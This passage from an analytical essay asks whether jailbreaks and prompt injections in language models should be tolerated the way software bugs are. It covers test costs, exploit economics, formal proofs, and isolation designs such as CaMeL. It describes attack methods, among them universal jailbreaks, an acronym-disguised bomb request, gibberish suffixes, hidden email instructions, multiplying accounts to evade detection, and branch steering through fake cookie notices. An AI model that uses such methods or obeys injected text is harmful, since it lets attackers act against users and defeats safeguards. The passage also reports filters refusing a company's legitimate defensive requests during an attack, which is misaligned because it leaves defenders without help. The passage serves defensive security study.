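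Even so, this is much longer than 10 minutes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for its 2025 predecessor. During a month's trial on real traffic, it would have refused only 0.05% of requests. Building such a defence still took a lot of money and labour. Willison describes an earlier test of a prototype in which 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to win rewards of up to $15,000.

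A jailbreak may also lower the quality of a model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, which normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Its score fell to 49% with one jailbreak and 32.3% with the other. Someone who needs a laboratory procedure to work would get little from a model that is wrong two-thirds of the time. But the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that lower quality less, and the UK institute's universal jailbreaks lowered it very little.

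The January test covered only weapons questions, so its results don't apply directly to hacking. The test shows that a developer can make one narrow kind of jailbreak difficult if the subject has few innocent uses. A hospital worried about malware or hidden instructions in its mail needs other evidence.

### The price of a prompt injection

Prompt injection has become harder as well. Anthropic reports that attackers had the lowest success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan prompt-injection test against Mythos 5, which shares its weights with Fable 5. The improvement was not uniform, since Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and an earlier Mythos model on safety tests in which models write code or operate a computer. Google DeepMind found similar evidence that prompt injection is harder. When it reused human-written attacks, under 1% succeeded, although its swarm of agents did much better.

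A success rate below 1% is not reassuring, because sending an email costs almost nothing. If one hidden instruction worked on 0.5% of the companies that received it, an attacker who sent it to 10,000 companies could expect to succeed at 50. In practice the results would be less evenly spread, because companies that use the same model in the same way tend to resist or fail together. The model's developer could also block the message for all of its customers once somebody reported it.

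An attacker can also test an attack before using it. Anyone can buy the same email assistant as the intended victim, fill a test mailbox with draft attacks and see which ones work, so the victim never sees the failed attempts. The developer might notice the tests, but a person testing instructions on his own mailbox looks much like a company checking its defences.

### How bugs became cheap in 2026

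Attacking software also became easier in 2026, mainly because of AI. The Center for AI Safety reports in its newsletter that about 70% of the websites whose server language can be identified use PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers. On 20 October, PHP's maintainers announced that they would release an emergency update for two vulnerabilities that could let an attacker take control of a server.

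Security researchers had long suspected that such an attack was possible. Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, writes that the idea dated from 2004 but that nobody could build a working attack. In 2026 two security companies, Calif and the Google-owned Wiz, each built one with AI. Calif used OpenAI's models.

Two groups finding the same flaws after 22 years also bears on whether to report bugs at all. Rescorla's case for leaving a flaw alone depended on a small chance that somebody else would discover it. If many people now search the same code with similar tools, that chance may be much larger than the 5.7% a year that RAND once measured, though one example isn't enough to tell how much larger.

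Details of the exploit leaked before the patch was ready. The fixes came out on 21 October, and the US National Security Agency told website owners to install them at once or take their sites offline. According to an opinion article in Mint, Canada, the UK and at least seven other countries took down government websites as a precaution. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw attempted attacks rise from thousands before the leak to millions, though many must have reached sites that already had the patch. The first fixes did not cover older versions of PHP, and volunteers did much of the work.

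On 17 November Calif announced a critical flaw in Java, a programming language that about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use. *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World* (Landymore, 2026) reports that, by Calif's account, one researcher using a new OpenAI cybersecurity model found the flaw in an hour and developed an exploit in two more. The AI usage cost less than $200. An attacker could use the flaw to get into Keycloak, a login system used by organisations such as NASA and the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

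The $200 covers one successful search. It leaves out the researcher's pay and the cost of any failed searches, of which there may have been many. The researcher also worked at a specialist firm and had a model intended for security work, so an ordinary criminal would probably have needed longer. Calif calls its method "centaur" hacking because it still depends on a skilled person. The firm also gains publicity from dramatic findings. But even if the true cost was fifty times higher, a way into some of the largest companies in the world would have cost only $10,000.

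Less prominent systems may be even cheaper to attack. Researchers at the security company Claroty developed exploits for a type of refrigeration controller in 28 minutes, with about $6 of AI usage. Attackers had recently disrupted the same kind of controller in French supermarkets, though nobody has confirmed that they used AI.

The Center for AI Safety reports that Google's security researchers found that the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month had doubled during the year because of AI. Empirical Security's count had more than tripled. Both counts cover flaws that people, many of them defenders, found and made public. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its largest ever update, many of them apparently found with the help of Claude.

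Some attackers use AI too. Microsoft also described a hacker who used an AI tool to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations, and Reuters reported on a criminal whose AI agents had broken into more than 100 companies. Other disruptions that autumn, such as bank outages and a failure of the US flight-control computers, have no established connection to AI.

### Failed attempts that the defender can see

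Hosted models have an advantage over most software that isn't measured in time or money. Every attempt to jailbreak one passes through the developer's computers, so the developer may notice it.

A simple calculation shows how much this can help. The numbers are illustrative, since no developer publishes the real ones. Let *p* be the chance that a single try succeeds, and let *d* be the chance that the developer detects a failed try and closes the account. The attacker gets another try only if the last one failed and went unnoticed, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Adding the chances of success on the first try, the second and so on gives

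*p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) + *p*(1 − *p*)²(1 − *d*)² + … = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and the developer detects 20% of failed attempts, the attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding before the developer closes his account. Without detection, he could keep trying until something worked. Detection therefore makes a fairly weak safeguard much more effective, even though it misses most failed attempts.

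The attacker can respond by opening more accounts. With twenty independent accounts, his chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.048)²⁰, or about 63%. Each account lasts just under five tries on average, so twenty give him nearly a hundred tries.

Better detection reduces the attacker's chances, though not to zero. If the developer catches half of all failed tries, one account has a 2% chance of success and twenty have about 33%. Connecting the accounts would help more, because a developer that recognises the same payment details or the same unusual requests can close all twenty together, leaving the attacker little better off than with one. Identity checks make each new account cost more, but they also put off honest customers.

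An attacker who wants to exploit PHP or Java can download the software and practise on his own machine. The owner of the target sees none of his failures, so *d* is zero during development. If a way in exists and each try has some fixed chance of finding it, the formula gives a probability of 1 that a patient attacker will eventually succeed. The owner can first notice the attack when the attacker uses the finished exploit, though isolation and monitoring may still limit the damage at that point.

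Some software is hard to search for flaws in private. A bank doesn't publish its website's code, so an attacker has to look for flaws by sending requests that the bank can record. A model with open weights has none of this protection, because a user can practise attacks on a private copy without risking an account ban.

Bug bounties and government tests don't account for the risk of detection, since the testers have permission to attack. A hostile customer might need more than six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5 if OpenAI kept closing his accounts. The extra time depends on *d*, which outsiders have no good way to estimate.

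### Cheap attacks and the limits of tolerance

On the published figures, jailbreaks are no longer generally cheaper than software exploits. At the same illustrative rate of $100 an hour, the Java exploit cost about $500, including the AI usage, and the jailbreak of GPT-5.5 cost $600. The comparison is rough, because both attacks were successes that someone chose to publish and both depended on experts. But it greatly weakens the objection that people can attack models in plain English, since a skilled person can now look for software bugs largely in plain English too.

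The jailbreak also gives an attacker less than the Java exploit, which opens a company's systems directly. An attacker with a jailbroken model still has to choose a target and get the model to do something harmful to it, and could fail or be detected at each stage. If the relevant measure is cost per unit of damage, a jailbreak could be more expensive than a bug, which supports premise 3.

The comparison is an awkward defence for releasing new models, because AI is what made bugs cheap to exploit. A developer who argues that its jailbreaks are no cheaper than today's bugs is comparing its product with a risk that similar products have increased. The same jailbreak would look much worse compared with the bugs of 2023. Calif and Wiz were using AI for defence, and their findings led to patches. But the safeguards on models such as Fable 5 exist to keep that ability away from attackers, and a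 full jailbreak removes them.

The reaction to the PHP flaws also shows that society stops tolerating bugs when they become cheap to exploit. Governments had run websites on PHP for decades, including the 22 years in which experts suspected that this kind of attack might be possible. They took sites down only when a working exploit was circulating and anyone could copy it. If universal jailbreaks cost a few hundred dollars, people who appeal to society's tolerance of bugs should see PHP as a reason for caution about models that could do serious harm.

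This justifies only limited caution, though. The governments withdrew particular websites until they could install a patch, and nobody proposed giving up PHP. The same policy for models would mean suspending a model, or restricting its dangerous uses, when somebody discloses a serious jailbreak, and restoring it after a repair. That is roughly what happened to Fable 5. But the PHP patch removed two flaws, while Anthropic's new classifier blocks most uses of one technique.

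Cheap searches for flaws could eventually make software safer than it was. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, Schneier points out that attackers can no longer use the Firefox flaws that Mozilla has fixed. He expects AI to favour defenders in the long run but to increase the danger in the short run, because many systems never receive patches and because finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing one. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the autumn that he no longer thought people could fix all the bugs and that they would need a different way to defend computers. If Schneier is right about the long run, software exploits will become expensive again, and the comparison between software and models will hold only if models become harder to jailbreak at a similar rate.

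The availability of other models also limits how much misuse a jailbreak-resistant model can prevent. An attacker won't spend weeks breaking into one if a free model can do the job. The UK institute estimates that open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones, and users can easily remove the open models' refusals. Strong safeguards therefore mainly give defenders time to find and fix flaws before the same abilities become widely available.

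Safeguards can also hinder defenders during those months. According to the article in Mint, the software company OpenCode was under attack for 48 hours in October and used leading AI models for help until their filters began refusing its requests. It regained access because an OpenAI programme for defenders, to which it had already applied, happened to accept it during the attack. Anthropic has since relaxed its safeguards to let Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, look for vulnerabilities in source code, but the model still blocks other risky work that both attackers and defenders do.

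## Whether failures can be listed and their probability bounded

Testers attacked Fable 5 for thousands of hours before its launch and still could not predict what the next attacker would find. Some critics of the argument from tolerated bugs take this as proof that premise 3 is false. They argue that engineers can list the bugs in a program, but nobody can list the ways a model might fail.

Engineers can't list all the bugs in a large program either. When Anthropic tested how well its models could find 21 old bugs in four open-source projects, the models also found 316 others, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). Maintainers had fixed or already knew about 189 of these, and Anthropic was reporting the remaining 127.

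The objection also treats three tasks as one: listing the kinds of failure a system can have, finding the cause of a failure that has already happened, and putting an upper limit on the chance of any failure. People can list kinds of failure about as well for models as for code, but they are much worse at finding causes in models. For both models and code, people learn less about the chance of failure from testing than most suppose.

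### Kinds of failure

MITRE's catalogue has more than 900 types of software weakness. Lists for language models are shorter and newer. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's aims and abilities. OWASP, a software security non-profit, keeps a list of the ten main risks in applications built on language models, with prompt injection at the top.

MITRE's entry for SQL injection describes a coding mistake, so a reviewer or a code scanner can search a program for every instance of it. An entry for role-play jailbreaks describes what an attacker does. Testers can try it, but the developer can't search the model's weights for the places where it would work.

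### From a failure to its cause

Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014, had a traceable cause. It was in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. A computer could send an OpenSSL server a short message, claim that it was much longer and ask for it back. The server then returned up to 64 kilobytes, including whatever was next to the message in memory, which could include passwords. The programmer had forgotten to compare the claimed length with the real one. Programmers could find the place in the code, add the comparison and look up the change that had introduced the mistake at the end of 2011.

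Nobody can yet do this reliably for a jailbreak, though researchers have made a start. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found one pattern of internal activity in each that accompanied refusals. When they removed the pattern, the model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. They also found that one kind of jailbreak, a string of apparent gibberish added to the request, worked by suppressing the same pattern.

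Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a single jailbreak in more detail in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The prompt disguised the word "bomb" as the initials of a harmless phrase and asked the model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, how to make one. Separate parts of the network produced the letters, and nothing in its activity represented a request about bombs until the model had written the word out. By then it had begun a sentence of instructions, and it refused only at the start of the next sentence.

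That explains the jailbreak and suggests what further training might change. But Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they worked on a simplified copy of the network. Explaining one jailbreak also doesn't identify a line of code that a programmer can correct, so the developer still has to retrain the model.

### What testers have covered

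Fuzzing is the main automatic way to look for bugs. A program called a fuzzer generates huge numbers of inputs, runs the software on them and checks for crashes. The better fuzzers also measure coverage, recording which lines of code each input ran and which path the program took at each branch, where it could go one of two ways. They keep the inputs that reached new lines or new paths and vary them to reach more. The coverage record also shows testers which lines have never run.

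Tests can cover every branch of a program while trying very few of the paths through it. A program with 40 independent branches has over a trillion possible paths, and Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) notes that testing checks only a tiny fraction of all possible paths. Claude Opus 4.6 found a flaw in CGIF, a library for making GIF images, that only a very specific sequence of operations would trigger. Anthropic said that tests covering every line and branch could still have missed it, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Finds 500+ High-Severity Flaws Across Major Open-Source Libraries* (2026). Anthropic also reports that the model found serious flaws, some of them decades old, in projects that fuzzers had already tested for millions of hours of processor time.

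Coverage can't prove that code is safe, but it does show testers some of what they have missed. Line coverage can't do even that for a language model, because the computer runs much the same code for every prompt. One request for a cake recipe covers nearly all of it. The difference between a safe reply and a dangerous one is in the numbers the code processes, which line coverage doesn't measure.

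In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei and colleagues proposed measuring how thoroughly a network has been tested by counting how many of its artificial neurons became active, a measure called neuron coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues evaluated it in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) and found that tests designed to raise neuron coverage exposed fewer defects and used less natural inputs. Both studies used image classifiers and other networks far smaller than a chatbot, so they don't settle the question for language models, but no replacement is generally accepted.

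Testers of language models usually make a grid instead, with dangerous subjects along one side and known jailbreak techniques or languages along the other, and try each combination. This is better than random testing, but it covers only the subjects and techniques that somebody has thought of, so it misses any new technique an attacker invents.

### What a proof rules out

Formal verification is a stronger method than testing for code. Engineers specify mathematically what a program must do and prove that it does so for every possible input. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms each step of the proof.

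The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls what every other program on the machine may use. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved that its 8,700 lines of C code behave exactly as their specification describes, which rules out crashes and memory corruption in those lines. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years. It assumed that the compiler (which turns C into machine code), the processor, some hand-written machine instructions and the start-up code were all correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors. The original proof also did not model timing, and in 2018 researchers revealed that many processors leak secrets through differences in timing.

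Leroy's C compiler, CompCert, comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C program specifies, provided the program is well defined. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers on randomly generated programs. They found hundreds of bugs in the other compilers, but after about six years of processor time, the only bugs they had found in CompCert were in parts that the proof didn't cover.

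Formally verified software has also withstood attack. The US defence research agency DARPA loaded specially built software, which included seL4, into a helicopter and invited expert hackers to take control. They failed, even though experts with that much access almost always find a way in, according to Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity*.

Until recently, such proofs were rare because of their cost. In October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI, published *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Working with Theorem, a verification company, the team had used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all already in OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for fuzzing open-source software.

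*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes how a team started from the small test programs that OSS-Fuzz uses to feed inputs to each library. Claude turned these tests into specifications and then wrote proofs about the machine code. The proofs were too long for anyone to read, but a proof checker called Rocq confirmed the steps, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning.

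Each proof shows that a program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points in the libraries and every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never test them all.

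Writing the proofs also exposed bugs. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a report by the news agency RBC-Ukraine, mentions a flaw in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, and another in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text. Claude fixed the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code.

These results strengthen the critics' case, because they widen the gap between what people can establish about code and what they can establish about language models. But the guarantees hold only for a mathematical model of Linux and one processor design, RISC-V, and only for programs that do one thing at a time. They also cover only crashes, so a library that returned the wrong answer without crashing could pass.

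### The need for a specification

A proof can be sound and still leave a program open to attack. The compression library lean-zip has a proof that decompressing a file it has compressed returns the original data, up to a gigabyte. kirancodes.me describes how a Claude agent ran the library on 105 million test inputs and found no memory errors in the library's code, but did find two bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), on jmason.ie, notes that both were outside what the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program depends on. The compression theorem also covers only files that the library made itself, while an attacker would send a file designed for the attack.

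The Ethereum Foundation lists what people still have to trust after a proof, including the underlying logic, the program that checks it and the specification. Independent checking can deal with much of the first two. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that programmers have written the checker for the proof language Lean several times in different programming languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others. The specification is harder to check, because somebody has to judge whether it describes what people want. Sundararajan calls this the problem of "intent capture" and doubts that anyone can fully automate it.

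Anthropic's test with the 21 old bugs suggests how much a specification helps. All of them were logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow. The model Claude Mythos 5 searched for each bug with only the code, and also with both the code and the broken rule. When it wrote informal proofs, it found eight bugs without the rule and all 21 with it. When it did ordinary code review, it found 11 without the rule and 20 with it. Some bugs may have been in the model's training data, since later Claude models could describe most of the older ones without seeing the code. That would have helped in both conditions, so it probably doesn't explain the difference.

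A language model has no such rule to check. Its specification would have to classify every possible reply in every context as acceptable or unacceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave, but these are written in ordinary language and take judgement to apply. When the Amazon researchers asked Fable 5 to "fix this code", experts who knew all the facts disagreed about whether the model should have complied, and a proof checker can't settle that disagreement.

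### Guarantees for neural networks

Engineers can prove properties of a neural network if the network is small and its task is precisely defined. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) verified properties of experimental networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. Each network had 300 neurons and took a few numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. A typical property was that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "no danger" stays within a set limit.

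For language models, the nearest thing to a proof against jailbreaks covers one type of attack. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence called erase-and-check against an attacker who adds up to 20 tokens of gibberish to the end of a harmful request.

1. Software removes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to 20.
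2. A safety filter examines the full prompt and each of the 20 shortened ones.
3. If the filter objects to any of the 21 versions, the system blocks the prompt.

One of the versions must be the harmful request without the gibberish, so the attack can succeed only if the filter would have missed the plain request. Using an open model as the filter, Kumar and colleagues could guarantee that it would detect over 90% of the harmful requests they tested.

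The guarantee disappears if the attacker rewords the request, because then no shortened version of the prompt matches the original. Checking also takes a lot of computation when gibberish can appear anywhere. To undo three insertions in a prompt of 100 tokens, the software would have to try 161,700 combinations, and each extra check adds to the chance of blocking a harmless prompt. Certification needs a precise description of what the attacker may change, and nobody has one for the ways a person can rephrase a question.

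Interpretability might eventually make proofs about models shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny networks to pick the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. The more they knew about how a network worked, the shorter the proof could be. But small errors in their account of the network added up from step to step, which they saw as a main obstacle to proofs about larger models. Agrawal and Gross also helped produce Anthropic's October report, in which Claude wrote proofs about ordinary software libraries.

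### What 198,000 clean attempts show

Without a proof, developers fall back on counting failures in tests. None of the roughly 198,000 attempts on the last of Anthropic's weapons classifiers got answers to all eight forbidden questions. The true success rate could still be above zero, which raises the question of how high it could be.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

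(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 in the bound 3/*n* comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 198,000 attempts, the bound is about 1.5 in 100,000. One technique did get answers to more than five questions. With one success instead of none, the bound rises to 4.7/*n*, or 2.4 in 100,000.

Even if the figure of 1.5 in 100,000 is accurate, a service that received a million such attempts a day could have 15 successes a day.

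The larger problem is that the bound applies only to new inputs drawn from the same source as the tested ones. If a model reveals secret information in response to one input in a billion, testers who try 198,000 random inputs have a 99.98% chance of missing it. Their bound will still be correct, since the failure rate for random inputs is below 1.5 in 100,000. But an attacker who finds that input can use it every time, so his success rate is 100%, which no number of random trials would have revealed.

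The people who tested Anthropic's classifiers were paid to attack them, so their attempts were much better than random, but they still reflected that group's methods. For the second-to-last version, 569,000 attempts bounded the failure probability at about five in a million, yet experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks. The attempts were also not independent. One person trying 500 variations of an idea learns less than 500 people each trying a different one, so the effective *n* is smaller than the number of attempts.

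It is better to bound the effort needed to find a jailbreak. The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last version without finding a universal jailbreak. If people of the same skill find them at a steady rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate is one per 579 hours. This at least measures time that a criminal would have to spend. The bound doesn't apply to someone with a better method, and once that person posts a jailbreak online, others can use it without spending time searching for one.

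For ordinary users, there are better estimates than 3/*n*. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) measured how likely each of a few thousand queries was to produce a bad answer, then used the pattern among the riskiest queries to predict the worst case among up to a thousand times as many. A developer can use this method to anticipate failures too rare to appear in its tests. The prediction depends on later queries resembling the tested ones, so it does not cover attackers, who deliberately choose queries that differ.

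Tests of ordinary software have the same limits. A fuzzer's clean record covers only the inputs it tried, and Anthropic said that some of the bugs in its October report had survived trillions of test runs. But engineers can also inspect the code itself. In the 2026 study of secrets hidden in prompts, a short check written in ordinary code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The 3/*n* bound on its failure rate is only one in 5,000, much weaker than the bound for the classifiers. Many engineers would still trust the check more, because they can read it.

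### Three billion hours

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, works out what it would take to establish the reliability of flight software by testing. It uses the target regulators set for failures that would crash an airliner, which is less than one in a billion hours.

The calculation is the same as before, with hours in place of attempts. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion hours, the testers need three billion hours without a failure. That would take about 342,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on ten thousand computers working in parallel. If the programmers changed the software, the testers would have to start again.

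Butler and Finelli also considered a way round this. If three teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output, each version might need to be only moderately reliable. But the calculation holds only if the versions fail independently, and confirming that would take about as much testing as before. Knight and Leveson (1986) had already found evidence against independence when they ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than chance would explain, because programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places.

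Passengers rely on flight software even though no one has measured its failure rate to the required level before it flies. A critic who wants developers to prove by testing that jailbreaks are extremely rare is therefore asking for evidence that nobody has for flight software. The argument from tolerated bugs is right that an unknown failure probability can't by itself disqualify a model.

Flight engineers accept failure probabilities too low to measure because they have evidence besides test results, from their strict development process and, for some components, from proofs, whereas a model's developer has mostly test results.

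Use after release supplies more data, and a popular model accumulates hours of use faster than an aircraft does. If ten million conversations were going on at any moment, the model would reach three billion hours in under two weeks. But the developer can count only the failures it notices, and a user who jailbreaks a model to write malware has no reason to report it, as a pilot would report a fault in the controls. Developers also replace their models every few months, and the count has to start again for each new model.

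### One model in many hospitals

A failure probability for one hospital also doesn't show whether other hospitals would fail at the same time. In a common-mode failure, a single cause disables many systems that people expected to fail independently.

Suppose that 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. On average there will be one failure a year, whether the failures are independent or share a cause. If they are independent, the chance of ten or more in one year is less than one in ten million, and patients can nearly always go to another hospital nearby. If they all come from one shared flaw, there is a 1% chance each year that all 100 hospitals fail together.

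Software already carries this risk. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites Heartbleed and Log4Shell as examples of one defect in a shared component that spread across the whole industry. Log4Shell, disclosed in 2021, was in a small library that Java programs use to keep logs. Because the library was often buried inside other products, many companies had to find out whether they had it before they could fix the flaw.

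A developer that hosts a model for many hospitals knows who they are and can update the model's safeguards for all of them at once. Maintainers repair shared libraries more slowly. According to the Atlantic Council, as of June 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of the vulnerabilities.

In other ways a shared model is worse than a shared library. Companies run many versions of a library with different settings, so an exploit may work on only some of them. Customers of a hosted model often use the same weights. Their instructions and connected tools still vary, so a hidden line of text that works against one hospital's mail system may fail at another. The model can also become unavailable to all customers at once, as Fable 5 did in June 2026.

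Designers of shared components can take more care at the start, as they did in the CHERI project, which adds memory protection to processors. A flaw in the CHERI design would be in every chip that used it and would probably be impossible to fix afterwards, so the researchers wrote machine-checked proofs of the design's main security properties. A model that thousands of organisations will share deserves similar care, but its developer has no proof of that kind.

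The other common response is to use more than one supplier, but this may help less with models than with most products. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) tested jailbreaks built on small open models against commercial models whose internals were not accessible. The attacks worked for about 88% of harmful requests on GPT-3.5, 54% on GPT-4 and 2% on Claude 2. Those models are long out of date, and the Claude 2 result shows that transfer is far from certain. Models also share ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Keeping a second company's model in reserve therefore protects a hospital well against an outage at the first company, but less well against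 a letter containing a hidden instruction, because a letter that fools the first model may also fool the second.

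## Limiting the damage when a model is compromised

A hidden instruction that compromises one model may also compromise its replacement, but a hospital can still limit what a compromised model can do. This suggests a middle position on tolerated bugs. Engineers accept some bugs in a browser or a chemical plant because a sandbox or a separate shutdown system limits the harm from any one of them. Under the middle position, a model vulnerable to jailbreaks or prompt injection is acceptable if the system around it would similarly limit the harm when the model does what an attacker wants.

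Limiting the damage makes premise 3 easier to defend. Even if jailbreaks are easier to find than bugs and harder to fix, they matter less when a successful one does little harm. But much of the burden then moves from the developer to the organisation that installs the model, which has to know everything the model can access.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when an outsider tricks it into misusing its authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record statistics there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer named the billing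 file for his debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the operators, and no way to indicate which it was using when it opened a file. Checking for the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files too. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference to a particular file that also carries permission to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for his output file, and the compiler uses its own capability for the statistics file. A customer who has no capability for the billing file can't direct output there.

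A model that reads email for its owner is in a similar position, because it has the owner's authority and reads text from strangers. David C argues that programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but that language models are "inherently confusable", since they don't separate instructions from data. Once someone had written the code, Hardy's compiler would reliably use each capability for its proper purpose, but a model with access to a mailbox and a bank account might use either because an email contained an instruction to do so.

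David C advises designers to assume that attackers will sometimes succeed in confusing the model, and to rely on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code outside the model that applies fixed rules to what the system may do. He also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't order refunds from a shop's accounts, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

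He also suggests logging failed attempts to use tools, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get an injection right. He writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies much of this advice. It divides an assistant's work between two models and an ordinary program. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, John.

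1. A planning model receives the user's request and no outside text. It writes a short program that reads today's calendar, formats the entries and emails the result to John.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the calendar and stores the contents under a name, such as *x*. The planning model never sees them.
3. To format the entries, the interpreter passes *x* to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return text, which the interpreter also stores.
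4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks it against rules about where data may go. A rule might say, for example, that calendar entries can go only to colleagues.

Suppose an outsider has sent the user a meeting invitation with a hidden instruction to forward her whole inbox to him. The quarantined model may try to follow the instruction, but it can't send email. The planning model can write a program that sends email, but it finished writing this one before the system read the calendar. Outside text therefore can't change which actions the program contains, their order or their conditions. This guarantee, called control flow integrity, doesn't depend on either model detecting the attack, so it holds however the attacker words the instruction.

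The guarantee doesn't cover the content of the actions. The hidden instruction could make the quarantined model write a false schedule, which the interpreter would send to John. The rules in step 4 can stop the schedule from going to a stranger, but they can't detect that it is false.

An attacker can also exploit branches in a program. If the user asks the assistant to cancel the later of any two meetings that clash, the program has to include a cancellation step. An attacker can then get a meeting cancelled by making the quarantined model report a clash that doesn't exist.

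### The cost in completed tasks

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, measured the overhead of this kind of isolation in a difficult setting, where agents operate a computer through its screen by clicking and typing. Such an agent normally looks at the screen after every step, but under CaMeL the planning model has to prepare for every screen the agent might meet without seeing any of them. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for simulated office tasks with named tools such as "send email".

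An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks in a standard test without isolation. With isolation, it completed 31 of those tasks (28%) on the first attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts. Reaching 57% in practice would require somebody to pick out an attempt that worked. Four failed attempts do little harm in a test, but they could do real damage in somebody's email account. Isolation also nearly doubled the amount of text the models processed.

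Foerster and colleagues report that a small open model did up to 19% better with isolation. But the isolated version had three attempts, and a much stronger model wrote its plans. On its first attempt, the isolated version completed 51 tasks, compared with 60 for the small model on its own.

The researchers also showed that attackers could exploit the branches in an agent's plan, an attack they call branch steering. Most plans for browsing the web include a step that dismisses cookie notices, so they put fake cookie notices in advertisements. The agent clicked on one and ended up on the attacker's website. Comparing the screen with the page's underlying code stopped only some versions of the attack. Asking another model to check didn't solve the problem either, because a check strict enough to catch the fakes also rejected many genuine notices.

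Screen-based agents are close to the worst case for CaMeL. Its rules about data need tools with a clear meaning, but a click at a point on the screen could log the user in or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues left those rules out of their tests for this reason. The losses should be smaller where engineers can give the model a short list of named commands. The quality of the planning model mattered most, so models newer than the 2025 ones in the study would probably complete more tasks.

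### Six ways to restrict an agent

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. It describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees. CaMeL is an example of the fifth design.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
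|---|---|---|
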